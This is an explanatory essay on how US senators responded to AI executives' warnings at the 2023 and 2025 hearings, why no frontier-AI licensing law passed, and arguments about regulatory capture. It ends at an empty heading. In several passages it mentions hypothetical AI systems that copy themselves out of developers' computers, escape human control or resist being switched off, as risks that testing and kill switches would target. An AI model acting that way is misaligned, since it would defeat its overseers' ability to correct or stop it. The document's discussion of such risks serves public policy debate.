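# How US lawmakers answered AI executives' risk warnings, and what reached legislation

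## What the executives asked for and how Congress makes a law

Since 2023, the heads of leading US artificial intelligence (AI) companies have told Congress that their own technology could cause grave harm and that the government should regulate it. The best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Senators of both parties agreed with them on the record. Yet by early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring a licence, a safety test or an outside audit for the most capable AI models.

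What reached legislation depended partly on the executives' requests, which differed from company to company and, in Altman's case, from year to year, and partly on how hard it is to pass any bill in Congress.

Altman told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). At a July 2023 hearing, Amodei gave a more specific warning about misuse. He described a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He also mentioned a longer-term risk that models might threaten humanity as they became truly autonomous. This fear is usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia,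 did not share it, and at a September 2023 hearing he called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction, not reality" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025).

Both fears are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in the spring of 2023, was a frontier model then but is far from one now.

### Five dates

- 16 May 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law: Altman asked for a licensing agency, safety tests and audits, while Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for rules on particular uses of AI.
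- 25 July 2023, the same subcommittee: Amodei asked for a secure supply chain for chips and models, compulsory safety tests before release, and public money for the science of testing.
- 12 September 2023, the same subcommittee: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, asked for licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for an independent agency.
- 8 May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee: Altman, Smith and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave asked for a hands-off approach and more investment in infrastructure, by the account of Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.
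- 12 September 2026, outside Congress: Amodei called on AI companies to slow development, and Altman and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Altman's position changed between 2023 and 2025. Lima-Strong reports that in 2025 he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then asked the four witnesses whether the country needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. The other three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

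By September 2026, Altman had changed his position again. Amodei had published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, quotes Altman agreeing in nearly the same words. The three executives wanted a slower pace and more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no consensus among the lawmakers who would have had to act on these requests.

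### Altman's three requests

The requests of May 2023 were responses to Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, as if they were "queen or king for a day". The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, gives Altman's answer word for word.

He would first create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also revoke licences and would ensure compliance with safety standards. Second, he asked for safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copying itself and getting out of its developer's computers. Third, he wanted independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would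 say whether a model met the stated thresholds.

Licensing is the strongest of these requests. A company would need government permission, which officials could withdraw, to develop or release certain models. Under an ordinary safety rule, a company can go ahead without permission and is held responsible later if it breaks the rule. The requests also depend on one another. The standards set what a model must achieve, the auditors check whether it has done so, and the threat of losing the licence gives the company a reason to comply. A law that kept the tests but dropped the licence would need some other penalty to enforce the standards.

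Altman's proposal based licensing on what a model can do, which is difficult to establish in advance. Amodei told the same subcommittee two months later that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that it was not easy to detect all of a system's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely. An agency that licenses development would need to know which projects fall under its authority before there is a finished model to test. One alternative is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Before training starts, a company can estimate how much computation it will use, but this is only a proxy for capability, and a model trained with less may turn out to be just as dangerous.

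Altman also limited his request for a licensing agency to AI systems that did not yet exist. When Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, suggested that labelling AI-generated images did not need a whole licensing scheme, he agreed that what models could do at that time did not require a new agency. He wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across all kinds of tasks, and added that this might take a long time.

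His fellow executives made somewhat different requests. Smith also asked for licences and an independent agency, but he added "safety breaks", which would work like a household circuit breaker on any AI system controlling the electricity grid or the water supply. Amodei's three recommendations in his opening statement included neither a licence nor a new agency. He wanted models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, with outside testers and government security experts taking part. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore asked for licensing in 2023, but the industry as a whole did not.

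### IBM's alternative

At the same hearing, IBM's Montgomery disagreed with OpenAI and urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation", which would govern the use of AI in particular settings rather than the technology itself. In Hendrix's transcript, her plan has four parts. The strictest rules would apply to the uses with the greatest risks. The government would clearly define which uses count as high-risk. Consumers would know when they were dealing with an AI system and could ask for a person instead. For the riskier uses, companies would have to carry out impact assessments showing how their systems performed on tests for bias and other effects on the public.

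Suppose a company trains a very capable general-purpose model. Altman's scheme would require permission based on what the model can do, regardless of who used it or why. IBM's scheme would impose few duties until someone used the model in, say, an election campaign, and the duties would then depend on that use.

Montgomery argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present risks while Congress designed a new body. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her on whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that the existing regulators were short of both money and legal powers. Montgomery agreed, which somewhat weakened her argument.

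Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and she did not see how a law about uses would separate the two. Her objection is strongest for the dangers that Altman and Amodei described. A model that copied itself out of its developer's computers could cause harm before any customer had chosen a use for it. IBM's approach looks much more sensible for hiring, lending or medical advice, where the harm depends heavily on the setting.

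### From a hearing to a law

Committees hold hearings to collect testimony and attract attention, and a hearing can end with nothing to vote on. None of these hearings was a step in passing a law. That process formally begins when a member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, a numbered text written in legal language.

Unlike a bill, a framework is only a published outline of intended legislation, with no legal text or bill number. A committee cannot send it to the Senate floor, and a court cannot enforce it. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who led the subcommittee together, introduced a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a few weeks before the July 2023 hearing. In September they published a framework for licensing, which Blumenthal described to the witnesses as "basically a blueprint for a path forward to achieve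 legislation". He hoped to have that legislation by the end of the year.

After a bill is introduced, the chamber's officers refer it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. AI falls under more than one committee. In the Senate, legal liability usually goes to Judiciary, and industry and technical standards to Commerce. The committee's chair decides whether to take a bill up, and most bills stop there. If the chair takes it up, members debate and amend the text, then vote on whether to send it to the full Senate.

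A bill that survives its committee needs time on the Senate floor. The majority leader largely controls the schedule, and an AI bill competes for time with budgets, nominations and emergencies. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, although the final vote takes only a simple majority. Neither party had 60 seats in these years, so most bills needed support from both parties. Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats at the start of 2023 and needed nine Republicans to reach 60. Republicans began 2025 with 53 seats and needed seven Democrats.

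The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, which saves days of floor time. Any senator can block the use of this procedure by objecting.

The House must then pass the same text. A simple majority is enough there, though the majority party's leaders decide which bills come to a vote. If the two chambers pass different versions, they must agree on one. The president signs the bill into law or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

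A bill must complete all of these steps within one two-year Congress. When a Congress ends, every unfinished bill dies and its sponsors must start again. The Congress that held the 2023 hearings ended on 3 January 2025. Cantwell complained at the 2025 hearing that seven bills had cleared the Commerce Committee the year before and then "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress.

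Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, told the May 2023 witnesses that the Senate's founders had meant it to slow things down. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrates legislative slowness with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

State law complicates the bargaining further. A federal AI statute could add to the states' rules, or it could override them with a single national rule, which is called preemption. Companies that face different requirements in California and Missouri have a reason to prefer one rule. If that rule is weak, a federal law may leave the industry with less regulation than before. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2025, promised a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation". He and the senators of 2023 could therefore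 all say that they wanted a federal AI law and mean nearly opposite things.

### The memory of social media

Senators brought up social media at all three of the 2023 hearings. In May, Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. In September, he warned that once AI was out, it would be even harder to contain than social media.

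Part of the failure they had in mind was a law Congress had passed, Section 230, a 1996 provision that largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Graham compared it to being able to sue the person who slanders you on a billboard, but not the company that owns the billboard. He then described a mother who complained to a platform three times that her child was being bullied and got no response. The child killed herself, and the mother could not sue. Durbin recalled that the shield was meant to give a new industry "some breathing space", and he was not happy with the outcome.

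Congress had also failed to pass new laws. Coons admitted that it had not delivered a data privacy law even though the industry had been asking for one, which suggests that a request from companies is not enough. Axios' *AI leaders* drew the same comparison the day after Altman testified, citing the missing privacy law as a sign of how hard it would be to pass AI legislation. In July Hawley blamed the leaders of both parties in the Senate, where he had seen "absolutely zero movement" towards putting meaningful technology legislation on the floor. He also noted that the companies were largely the same ones: Google, Microsoft and Meta.

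Altman resisted the comparison with social media, telling senators that "this is not social media" because a chatbot is a tool people use to make something. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who testified beside him, distinguished reproducing content from generating it. The distinction matters for Section 230 because the law protects companies from liability for what other people post, and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own product. Altman told Graham that he did not think OpenAI was claiming the protection.

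The comparison has proved more accurate as a guide to what Congress would do. In May 2023 Durbin was proud that his committee had just unanimously approved four bills against the abuse of children online. More than three years later, ABC News reported that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled and that Congress had still imposed no rules on AI.

Some senators saw no mistake in how Congress had handled the internet in the 1990s. Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by praising Congress's "light touch" and credited it with much of America's economic lead over Europe. His main example was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which includes Section 230.

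## The view that the warnings were rare candour and called for a licensing agency

The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record lists thirteen senators at the hearing of 16 May 2023. They were impressed that the companies themselves wanted rules. Durbin called the day "historic" and could not recall large corporations ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". He said many of his colleagues had built careers on keeping government out of the economy, and now he was hearing "stop me before I innovate again". Hardly any senators at the hearing defended the light-touch regulation that Cruz, who was not there, would praise two years later.

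GeekWire (2023) set Altman apart from earlier technology executives because he invited oversight and wanted it to fall mainly on the few companies, including OpenAI, that could train the most powerful models. Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain why OpenAI had started as a nonprofit. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said that his pay covered health insurance and that he held no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

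Blumenthal's praise is the most interesting because he had spent most of his career in enforcement, including twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general. He had heard plenty of industries say they favoured rules, "but not those rules", and they always turned out to dislike every rule on offer. He sensed that these witnesses' willingness to take part was "genuine and authentic". Marcus criticised the companies much more harshly and thought their plan amounted to "Trust us", but he said on the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting beside him.

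### From a warning to a licence

No senator laid out the whole case for an agency in one place. Several of them supplied parts of it, though, and together the parts make a respectable argument:

1. The companies that build the most capable models know best what those models can do.
2. A company that warns about its own product speaks against its commercial interest, so its warning is credible.
3. Congress moves too slowly, and knows too little about the technology, to write the detailed rules itself.
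4. Congress should therefore create a specialist agency that grants licences and can take them away.

Graham did the most to connect AI's dangers to the need for licensing, and Altman agreed with him at every step. Graham named statutes, lawsuits and agencies as the three tested ways to protect consumers from a product, and he saw no statute for AI. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an AI agency that was "more nimble and smarter than Congress" and that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence.

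Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, reached the same conclusion from his experience in both chambers. He had decided that it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology" and that the country "absolutely" had to have an agency. He cited the independent commissions Congress had created as precedents, one when railroads were harming farmers' interests and another when Wall Street had no rules. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission in the House the year before, and he planned to bring it back.

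The nuclear comparison works well for the size of the harm. A reactor meltdown hurts people who never bought its electricity, and no later fine can undo that, which is a reason to require permission in advance. But nuclear regulators also know what they are measuring. Russell, a witness in July, told the subcommittee that designers of nuclear plants originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Regulators later raised the figure to a million years and then to ten million. He thought the understanding of AI systems was still in its "infant stages", and nobody in 2023 could have given a comparable number for a language model. Amodei warned at the same hearing that without a way to measure the risk, the whole regulatory apparatus would become "a rubber stamp".

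Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman in May to try to define which models would need a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but officials would have to lower it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities. When Ossoff pressed him, he gave as examples a model that could help create novel biological agents and one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" what people do or believe.

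Altman's second example conflicts with his wish to license only future systems. He had already told Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and Marcus had mentioned an unpublished paper which found that opinionated language models changed their users' views. Taken literally, the example might have required a licence for OpenAI's existing products. It would be unfair to hold Altman to the wording, because he was answering off the cuff after offering to send Ossoff something more thoughtful, but his answer does show how much of the scheme nobody had yet worked out.

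Only Congress can create the agency, which weakens the complaint about a slow Congress. Graham thought that creating it "should be easy". Bengio, another of the July witnesses, gave a better reason for delegation, one that would apply even if Congress worked quickly. He said nobody knew what the right rules would be in one, two or three years, so no statute could contain them all.

Durbin worried instead that even a great American agency might control American companies but have no power over whatever "bombard[s] us from outside". Altman replied that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent, and that the United States could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to get other countries to cooperate. He admitted that the idea sounded naive.

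Blumenthal supported an agency but raised the most practical objection to it. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without money and scientists, "you guys will run circles around them". He could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and said this was true of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, among others. In July, Russell argued that no government agency could match the money flowing into start-ups that were trying to build artificial general intelligence. He had seen estimates of about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the entire budget of the National Science Foundation.

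Putting the burden of proof on the companies would partly answer Blumenthal. Marcus wanted a review like the FDA's, in which a developer makes the case that the benefits outweigh the harms and qualified outsiders check it. Russell suggested that the government should force a system off the market if it broke certain rules, and keep it off until the company could demonstrate that the system would never break them again. Officials who judge a safety case need fewer scientists than the company that prepares it, but they still need good ones.

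### How far Altman spoke against his interest

A large sacrifice by a company is some evidence that its candour is sincere, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would try to give up little.

Altman's testimony did have drawbacks for OpenAI. He told Welch that the regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source developers should have more room. An executive who tells senators that his industry could do great harm may also frighten his own customers. But most of the burden would come later, because the licence would cover systems that OpenAI had not yet built.

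Hawley asked each witness about a more immediate sacrifice, the six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that a public letter had called for that spring. Altman declined to support it. He wanted audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training, and he asked what anyone would do when the six months ran out. His refusal counts little against him, because he also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. By his own account, then, a pause would hardly have affected the company. The senators were no keener. Blumenthal compared a flat stop to "sticking our head in the sand", and Booker said that nobody was pausing.

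O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press on the day, wrote that Altman and other industry leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned against rules they considered too heavy-handed. This position is uncomfortably close to the attitude Blumenthal was glad not to find. He could not yet tell whether the witnesses held that attitude, because an industry shows that it dislikes every actual rule only when somebody writes one, and the subcommittee had no licensing text to show them.

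Altman reversed his position in May 2025, in testimony that Fortune (2025) found very different from his first appearance. The reversal makes his 2023 testimony look less credible, but it does not prove that he was insincere then. He may have changed his mind, and the politics had changed too. Still, the senators who praised him had treated his request for a licensing agency as a settled position, and he held it for less than two years.

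Amodei has a better claim than Altman to have spoken against his interest. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told the subcommittee that strict testing standards might well cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Altman said nothing in May that investors would have disliked as much. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) noted that Anthropic had taken longer than rivals such as OpenAI to release products. Delay is better evidence of candour than testimony because it costs a company revenue, though a young company may be slow for ordinary reasons.

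In the same testimony, Amodei explained why developers should build AI at all, given these warnings. He said that the benefits would be profound if developers could control the risks, and that America's adversaries would have the technology if America gave it up. He also said that the best protections against powerful AI often required powerful AI, so a safety company needed to work at the frontier. These reasons are coherent, but they all support what Anthropic was already doing. A sceptic would want to know what evidence could make the company stop.

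Even if the executives were completely sincere, their warnings would not show that a licensing agency was the right response. An executive can honestly fear a technology and still prefer the remedy that suits his company, and both Hawley and Marcus warned in May that industry might capture an agency. Companies' knowledge of their models also doesn't give them special knowledge of how to design a regulator.

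The case for a licensing agency is stronger if it does not depend on the companies' candour. Bengio and Russell, both university professors, gave warnings at least as grave as Altman's, and both supported licensing. A senator who trusted them could support an agency without deciding whether Altman meant what he said.

### What senators heard in May

The argument for a licence also depends on what sort of danger the executives were warning about. At the May hearing, Blumenthal read Altman a sentence Altman had once written, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he said was his own biggest nightmare in the long term.

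Altman talked about jobs instead of correcting him. He said that GPT-4 was a tool and "not a creature", that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Montgomery then described IBM's training programmes. Marcus gave his own view on employment, then said that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman spoke of significant harm to the world only after this. He said it could happen "a lot of different ways" but described none of them.

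Hawley questioned him next, about elections. He cited a paper showing that language models could predict people's answers to opinion surveys, and he feared that campaigns or foreign governments would use such predictions to steer voters. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then asked whether OpenAI would train on Nashville songwriters' work without their consent. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about queues at a polling station, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address.

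Near the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but he also wanted time for the more capable systems. Blumenthal, who had talked to Altman privately, replied that the greater danger might be closer than many people realized.

Moments later Hawley read out the list of harms he had been keeping: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour, manipulation of their opinions, and damage to free elections. "Did I miss anything?" he asked. The list omitted loss of control, which Altman and Blumenthal had just alluded to. But Hawley had introduced the list as the risks of generative AI "even in its current form", and in 2023 those did not include an AI system escaping human control. In his opening statement, he had also asked whether AI would turn out more like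 the printing press or the atom bomb.

Hirono came closer to the warning. She agreed with Altman that artificial general intelligence was a different matter from fake images, because by then "we're talking about major harms". She could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, but thought any such scheme would have to be forward-looking.

Kennedy was blunter. Before asking the witnesses what reforms they proposed, he told them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that there was probably "a berserk wing" of the AI community that could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us".

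Kennedy's question drew a more direct answer than Blumenthal's. Altman tied his proposed safety standards, which included a test for self-copying models, to the third assumption. His answer still did not quite match the question, because Kennedy had described people doing terrible things with AI, while Altman's test was meant to catch a model doing something nobody had asked for. Kennedy did not pursue the difference, and his remaining questions were about who could run an agency and how much Altman earned.

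The law firm Akin Gump (2023) sent out a summary the same day. Its list of the senators' concerns covered intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security, but not catastrophe. The firm also reported that members had called for a federal agency.

This probably happened partly because senators turned an unfamiliar warning into problems they already knew. Klobuchar had just introduced a bill on AI in political advertisements, and she and Kennedy had another to help local newspapers bargain with technology platforms. Blackburn's state depends partly on the music industry. Several senators had worked for years on children's online safety. Unlike Altman's worst case, which he did little to describe, these harms had victims whom senators could meet, and some were already the subject of bills.

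The change of subject weakens the case for an agency. Licensing frontier models makes sense if the fear is that one will help make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, because punishment afterwards comes too late. It makes much less sense as a response to job losses, which even a safe model could cause. The more senators took the warning to be about elections, copyright and employment, the less reason they had to want the agency that Altman was proposing and several of them had just endorsed.

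### The July hearing

Ten weeks later, on 25 July 2023, the subcommittee heard Amodei and the two professors, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Russell had spent most of the previous decade on the problem of control, which he put as a question: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists only five senators present. Blumenthal remarked that many senators were flying back to Washington that day.

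This time Blumenthal began with the danger of AI escaping human control, a subject he had turned into a question about jobs in May. He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was scary, and that the idea of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" held their attention. He told the witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced those nightmares, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He had concluded that the country needed a regulator that would both write rules and fund research into countermeasures, for instance against an AI that resisted being switched off.

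Even so, his first question was about the 2024 election. He acknowledged that he chose it because nothing "focuses the attention of Congress" like an election.

In his written testimony, Amodei sorted the risks by when they would arrive. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as problems already present. The misuse of systems that had become good at science and engineering would follow in two or three years. He put loss of control last and gave no date for it.

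He based the middle date on the speed of progress, which he measured by multiplying three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to five-fold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Together, these imply growth of about six- to twenty-fold a year. This figure measures what goes into a model, and a twenty-fold increase need not make the model twenty times as dangerous. But that pace does explain why he told senators to write policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years.

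Amodei based his biological warning on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. The study examined whether AI models could help with the steps in making a biological weapon that normally take specialised expertise and can't be learned from Google or a textbook. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that trend and warned that, without safeguards, models could eventually fill in all of them.

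Senators had little means of checking this. Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", presumably because a fuller account would have helped the wrong people, and he offered private briefings. He said that officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. He also said that the forecast was an extrapolation from partial help to complete help. The subcommittee therefore had to judge a company's candour again, although Amodei's claim was far more definite than any Altman had made.

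Amodei made much more cautious claims about loss of control. He wrote that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", but he believed they were "at least potentially real". Because they were abstract and distant, he thought it might be best to approach them "indirectly", by dealing with nearer risks as practice. He gave them half a sentence in his spoken opening. Senators may have preferred to talk about elections, but in both hearings the executive testifying also led them away from the most extreme risk.

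Amodei asked for safety tests at regular checkpoints during training as well as before release, so that developers could catch a dangerous ability early. The tests would cover biological, cyber and radiological risks first, but could also measure whether a system was able to escape control. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House some testing of this kind the previous Friday, but Amodei wanted the law to require it for all models.

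He suggested NIST as the overseer, but when Hawley asked for final recommendations, he said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency or gave more power to existing ones. He was concerned about speed and wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, though he saw some chance that 2024 would already be too late. He did not ask for a licence, but requiring a model to pass a test before anyone can use it is close to licensing its release.

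The professors went further. Bengio wanted licences for the people and organisations that develop powerful systems, and a single agency so that the United States could present one position to other countries. He guessed that the right regulation and liability rules might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but did not explain how he reached that number. Russell had "no doubt" that the country would need an agency, because he expected AI to eventually produce most of the country's economic output. He also proposed a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

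Blumenthal took these ideas seriously, and his questions led from the fear of losing control to more specific proposals than anyone had reached in May. In his second round, he imagined an AI that decided on its own to develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and asked whether the law should require developers to be able to shut a system down. Amodei said it should, because developers would sooner or later test a model, believe it was safe and find out that they were wrong. Blumenthal then pointed out that an AI company that discovered something alarming in its own system had no duty to tell anyone, and all three witnesses supported a duty to report.

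He was almost alone in this. Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, and he questioned Amodei closely about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million and at least 10 percent of the company. Amodei had advised securing the supply chain, so Hawley asked whether to ban Chinese components and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Amodei said he was more worried that a criminal group or a foreign state would steal a finished model.

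Hawley then turned to contractors in Kenya, who, according to The Wall Street Journal, had screened violent material for OpenAI for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Klobuchar asked about faked candidates and telephone scams, and Blackburn asked about privacy and country music. These were reasonable questions, but none was about an AI system acting by itself.

After the hearing, each side emphasized the issues it already cared about. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, praised the senators in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for a substantive discussion of existential risk and selected quotations to show it. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quoted his warning about what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it", then covered election security under the first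 heading. Senator Josh Hawley's office told his constituents in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he had asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, the safety of supply chains and the offshoring of jobs.

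## The view that the rules would protect the companies asking for them

Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said that American companies might slow down and let China or someone else get ahead, and that the rules might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus added what he called the other obvious danger, regulatory capture. In Hendrix's transcript, Marcus describes something like greenwashing, in which the government appears to act, "nothing really happens", and the burden keeps out "the little players".

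Regulatory capture means that a rule or an agency comes to serve the companies it should restrain. Scholars disagree about how much the term covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who includes any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that standard, most successful lobbying is capture, even lobbying for a good law. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count only cases where the industry influences policymakers and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. Their test is more useful here because nobody disputes that the companies tried to influence Congress.

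The charge against the executives usually combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. One is that they are insincere, either because they do not believe their warnings or because they do not want the rules they request. Internal messages would be the best evidence, and private lobbying against a rule that a company supports in public would be nearly as good. How the companies behaved once lawmakers drafted rules is also useful evidence. A financial motive is much weaker evidence, since people often sincerely believe things that are good for their business.

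A separate claim is that the rules would favour large, established companies whatever anybody intended. Testing this claim doesn't require knowing executives' motives. The evidence would be the text of the rule, the cost of complying with it, and the number of new companies that entered other industries after governments imposed similar rules.

The industry might also come to control the agency years after Congress created it. Signs of this would include officials moving between the agency and the companies, reliance on the companies for information, and weak enforcement. The agency does not exist, so nobody can check it for these signs, and the prediction depends on how other agencies have turned out and how closely AI resembles the industries they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons to expect trouble with AI: the technology changes fast, the companies know more than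 the officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

An executive's motives for requesting a rule do not determine whether it would work or whether it would protect his company.

### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They give politicians votes and money in return for things that only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices and limits on new competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let one new airline onto the main national routes since its creation in 1938. An industry can win such favours at the public's expense because each company gains a great deal, while each customer loses too little to object.

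A licence controls who may enter a market, so Altman's request looks like the kind Stigler had in mind. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro make this argument in an essay for Econlib, a free-market economics site. They describe his licences and safety tests as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry", and argue that OpenAI could protect its profits by having the government reduce the number of its competitors instead of by improving ChatGPT. They infer his motive mostly from the fact that OpenAI stood to gain. They also leave out his request to spare smaller developers, which matters a great deal to whether the rules would keep competitors out.

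Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules often come with a moral argument. He used the example of laws that stopped shops selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also liked them because the legal shops were shut that day. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers quietly helped.

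The Baptists in Yandle's story may be sincere, and a Sunday law may still reduce drinking. In the AI debate, Bengio and Russell were closest to the Baptists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the same story in a June 2023 essay and cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. But that role fits them awkwardly, because Altman and Amodei also made the moral argument themselves, as the Baptists did.

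Steven Salop and David Scheffman's 1983 paper on raising rivals' costs explains why a company would welcome a rule that raises its own costs, which neither Stigler nor Yandle quite explains. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit a large company sells, and $5 to the cost of each unit its smaller rivals sell. The rivals cut production or close, and the market price rises by, say, $3. The large company now earns $2 more on each unit. In general, it gains on each sale whenever the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. It can gain this way without bribing anyone or employing former officials.

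### What a fixed cost does to a small company

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year for testing, auditors and lawyers, regardless of size. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%, a share 200 times as large, and would probably close or sell itself.

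If the law has a compute threshold, and the large company trains above it and the small one below it, the large company still pays 0.2% and the small one pays nothing, so the law slightly favours the small company. This is close to what Altman had in mind when he asked Congress to spare start-ups and open-source work. The complaint that licensing would crush small developers is weak against that version of his proposal.

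The objection still has some force, because the small company avoids the cost only while it trains small models. If it raises money from investors to train one large model before its revenue has grown, it owes the full $20 million, which is again 40% of its revenue. A revenue threshold avoids this problem. If the threshold were $500 million, a company that had just crossed it would pay 4% of its revenue, which is unpleasant but survivable. However, the law would then not cover a company with little revenue and a dangerous model.

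A licensing requirement can also do more damage than the cost of compliance, because an agency may take a year to decide, or refuse. A company with many products can wait, but a start-up with one model may run out of money. Officials would also have to keep adjusting the threshold, which Altman himself expected to move as training methods improved, and the largest companies would have the most lobbyists present each time.

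An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed the idea that regulation would keep competitors out, because training a single model can already cost a billion dollars. Spending $20 million on compliance would add only 2% to that. The same high costs made Crombie and Nicastro more concerned, because entry is already difficult before a regulator makes it "virtually impossible". The economist is right if compliance only costs money, but 2% understates the obstacle if officials can also refuse permission.

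### Suspicion in Congress

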